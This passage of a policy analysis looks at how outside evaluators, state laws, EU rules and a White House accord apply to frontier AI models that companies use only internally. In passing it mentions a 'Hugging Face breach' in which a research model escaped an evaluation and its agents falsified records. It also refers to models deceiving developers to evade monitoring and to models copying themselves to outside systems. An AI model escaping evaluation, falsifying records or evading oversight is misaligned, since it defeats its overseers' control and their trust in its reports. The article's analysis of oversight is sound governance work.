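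OpenAI's main reply to its critics is that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It told Boise State Public Radio that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and help establish good practice, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, but the AI Evaluator Forum has already published minimum operating conditions for outside assessments, and Transluce will use them to document the terms it worked under. A company also doesn't need an industry standard to let evaluators read Slack or interview staff privately. According to Reuters, METR proposed private interviews the day before Anthropic announced its arrangement.

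### Would these arrangements reveal a model used only internally?

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to do the assessment, what terms to agree on, what to publish, and where to take serious concerns. The answers matter most for a model that a company uses for its own research and never intends to release, because no launch will prompt a test.

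METR's work at Anthropic covers the company's risks and practices in general, so it should include internally used models. OpenAI's agreements cover only particular models or training runs. Apollo will get selected unreleased models, and Transluce will get at least one internal-only model. METR's alignment assessment covers a single training run, which could produce internal models, released ones or both. A specialised prototype that a few researchers use, like the one in the Hugging Face breach, could fall outside all three OpenAI agreements.

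Evaluators might still hear about such a prototype if they can gather information freely enough. METR's team at Anthropic can talk to staff whom the company encourages to be open. An evaluator at OpenAI who has no access to Slack and can speak freely only to approved employees is much less likely to come across a model that nobody has mentioned.

An assessment's length and timing matter because staff may use an internal model for only a few months. If they start using one at a random point in the year and use it for two months, a single six-week assessment that year has about a 28% chance of overlapping with that use at all, and a four-month assessment has a 50% chance. A continuous presence would always overlap. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with visits of flexible length only as an interim measure.

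The terms also govern an evaluator's requests to see more. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant such requests unless they can give a specific reason to refuse. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic again looks best for publishing findings. METR can report on incidents without approval, and the publicly listed categories of information that can be redacted don't include the mere existence of an unreleased model, though METR can't publish details of its architecture. Apollo plans to cover internal use in one of its two reports, but OpenAI can remove the supporting evidence. Transluce's public results will cover only released models. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every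 quarter, which none of OpenAI's four agreements appears to require.

METR's March pilot had no publicly known formal procedure for evaluators to raise serious concerns, although Anthropic fixed one problem within 24 hours of hearing about it. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if nothing else works. They concede that companies may resist that last step while assessments are voluntary. Transluce can take disagreements about access and redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete, unredacted findings. The committee will therefore learn of anything alarming that Transluce finds in an internal-only model, but Transluce will not be free to publish it.

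## Does any law require outsiders to examine a model before internal use?

None of the American state laws on advanced AI requires an outsider to test a model before a company's own staff use it. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York will do so from January 2027. A summary may arrive months after that use begins. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, though these will check whether a company complies with the law. European rules require outside tests of some models, but it is unclear whether they apply to a model that a company never sells.

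| Instrument | Does it cover internal use? | Does an outsider get the model? | When does the duty fall due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | No, the state gets summaries of risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | No, the state gets summaries of risk assessments | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule |
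| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Probably, through the developer's safety framework | Not necessarily, since the audit covers compliance | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Unclear if the developer never places the model on the market | Yes, for models in scope, with two exceptions | Mainly before the developer places the model on the market |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear, though companies promise an external auditor | No legal deadline |

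### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53 applies to any developer that has started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a research variant of a large released model is probably covered too. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, except when access is given mainly for developing or evaluating the model (statute text in *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, a database of AI laws). A large developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to publish one for a model it never deploys.

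Every large developer must also publish a separate safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and how it uses third parties to assess such risks. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

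The company only has to describe its approach. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so one under which outsiders never test internal models could comply. But the company must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promised in its framework to arrange outside testing before extensive internal use would therefore be legally bound to do so. The penalty for breaking that promise would be small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to these duties.

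OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law and the European code, allows it to seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, but doesn't commit it to doing so. The framework covers released models and, "in some cases," risks from internal models circumventing oversight. California's law covers catastrophic risk from internal use more broadly, with circumvention of oversight as one example. The law would cover the risk of an employee using an unrestricted internal model to design a biological weapon, but the framework's stated scope doesn't seem to include that case. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may cover it.

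The law also doesn't define "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out. The word could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, or how far they rely on its results. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, but the evaluation it escaped from involved tens of thousands of agents. Lawmakers would find it hard to draw a precise line, because a model that automates research does useful work and helps develop its successor at the same time. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research.

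Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, without needing its agreement. The statute doesn't list what a summary must contain, so the developer may not have to name its internal models or describe their permissions. Kwon and Casper note that the state doesn't receive the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify the summaries. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't request them.

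A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly analysis. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't include them.

The state may also learn about an internal model after something goes wrong. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it and state whether it involved internal use. All but one of the listed types of incident require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

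It's unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify. OpenAI's agents falsified some records, and the exception for tests of deception may not apply because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking. But someone would still have to show that the agents were trying to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring and that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, and companies can't use contracts to prevent those reports. Employees with other responsibilities have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

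### New York's stricter version

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies California's text, including its definition of "deploy", and its disclosure and reporting rules don't give any outsider a right to test a model. It is stricter in some respects. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, and they need the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did.

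New York can also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's provision on sharing lists only incident reports and employees' reports. New York officials could send a worrying summary to CAISI, which could then ask the company for the model, though the company could refuse.

The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Large developers must register with the state, but they only have to provide information about their owners, offices and contacts. Kwon and Casper observe that the register will therefore identify the developers without revealing what they use internally.

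The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that state guidance now sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

New York also launched a research centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. The centre might eventually test internal models, but the Act's reporting rules don't require companies to provide those models.

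### Illinois's auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028.

Illinois's wording on using third parties to assess risk is identical to California's. If Illinois also copied California's wording on internal use, which seems likely, an auditor would have to check whether the company assessed the risk from internal use as its framework promised. This would give outsiders a role that California and New York don't require.

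An auditor might be able to confirm that a company followed its own framework by using documents and interviews, without running the model. Suppose the framework lets staff use a new model after a one-day internal check. An auditor who confirms that the check took place would find that the company complied, even if the check missed something serious.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the government examine the model itself. According to Kwon and Casper, developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But the department would need to know which developers to ask. The bill enforces its rules by barring developers from releasing a model unless they comply, which wouldn't deter a company that plans to use the model only internally.

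### Does European law apply to a model that nobody sells?

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

The Code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", so giving outsiders a summary wouldn't be enough. It exempts a developer if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The first exemption should rarely apply to a company's most capable internal model, which by definition can do more than the models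 it has released.

It is unclear whether the duty applies to internal models. The Act applies to AI systems, meaning models together with the software around them, that a company places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use" in the EU. A company's internal coding agent seems to fit that description. But the Act's provision on scope refers to general-purpose *models* only when they are placed on the market.

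Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. Under this recital, when a developer builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Staff usually use a model through software that gives it tools and permissions, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside companies.

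The rest of the recital complicates this reading. It excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 similarly treat a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might meet that test, while a prototype used by a few researchers might not. The recital's sentence about systemic risk seems to favour covering the strongest models in either case, but a recital only guides interpretation and can't create a duty.

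A developer could also rely on the Act's research exemptions. One covers research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Kwon and Casper think it probably ends when internal use begins. The other covers systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". They read this as meant for systems such as models built to study deception, and argue that it shouldn't cover a model used to speed up commercial AI development. Their argument is convincing for a coding agent that hundreds of engineers rely on, but less so for an experimental model that researchers are still studying, because the company can plausibly claim that development hasn't finished.

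Delaney and colleagues are more cautious, calling the European rules "less clear-cut" than the American ones. But they find signs that the Code's drafters had internal use in mind. The Code defines "use" to include use by the developer, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and requires protection against models that sabotage the company or copy themselves to outside systems. Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how a model has been used to develop or oversee other models. These provisions matter a great deal for models the Act already covers, but they can't extend its scope to other models.

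Kwon and Casper write that regulators would mainly receive a company's high-level safety framework for internal-only systems, because the Code requires detailed Model Reports only when a developer places a model on the market. This conflicts with their argument from Recital 97 that internal use counts as placing a model on the market. If it does count, the company should also owe the detailed report, and presumably the outside evaluation. If it doesn't, the company may owe neither.

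Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. No American state law described here gives outsiders such a power. But the Commission can choose whether to use it, and the Act doesn't require an evaluation before the developer's staff start using a model. The Commission also has to know what to request, which Kwon and Casper identify as the main problem with such powers when a model hasn't been publicly released.

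The European rules may be more useful for released models that companies also use internally. In its framework, OpenAI commits to updating a model's report if it integrates the model into its own systems in a way that materially increases risk. It will also consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. But OpenAI itself decides whether an update is needed, and an update may not involve another outside test.

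### A voluntary promise in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

An external auditor could examine internal use more closely than the officials who read California's summaries. But an audit of a company's controls may check only that staff follow procedures, and the promise of an auditor doesn't guarantee that anyone will test a model before staff use it. OpenAI has linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to the Accord, though the agreements cover only selected models and training runs.

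State law could make such promises more binding. A company that wrote the Accord's audit into its California framework would have to carry it out or face a penalty. SB 53 also bars developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### One unreleased model, followed through the rules

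Suppose a large American developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Staff in San Francisco and New York use it for research from 1 March to 31 August 2027, and the company retires it without releasing it. The company has signed both the European Code and the White House Accord.

On 1 March, no American law requires anyone outside the company to have tested the model. The company must describe in its framework how it reviews risk before extensive internal use, and it must follow that description. It may be able to decide for itself whether this use is extensive.

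If the company reports to California at the end of each calendar quarter, its first summary after staff start using the model is due on 31 March, after 30 days of use. The next two are due on 30 June and 30 September, the last of these a month after the model is retired. If the company has chosen a half-yearly schedule instead, California may receive nothing until 30 June, after 121 days of use. New York should receive similar summaries on its own deadlines because staff there use the model. If the company had developed and used the model only in San Francisco, New York might receive nothing about it.

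If the model deceived the company in May to disable its monitoring, and this materially increased the risk of catastrophe, the company would have to report the incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Both reports would have to state that the incident involved internal use. The public might learn of it only from the states' anonymised annual reports due in January 2028, California's second and New York's first.

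The first Illinois audits also come in 2028, when the model is no longer in use. An auditor might find records of the model's risk assessment but could not affect how staff had used it. Under Executive Order 14409, the government access period would never start, because the company never planned to give the model to partners. The Accord's auditor might examine the company's controls while the model was running, depending on the audit's timing and scope.

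The EU would probably receive nothing specific about this model, since nobody used it there. If ten engineers in Dublin had also used it for their daily work, the company might have had to let independent evaluators test it first. That would follow if Kwon and Casper are right about Recital 97 and neither of the Code's exceptions applied. Otherwise, the company might owe European regulators only the general safety framework it had already written.
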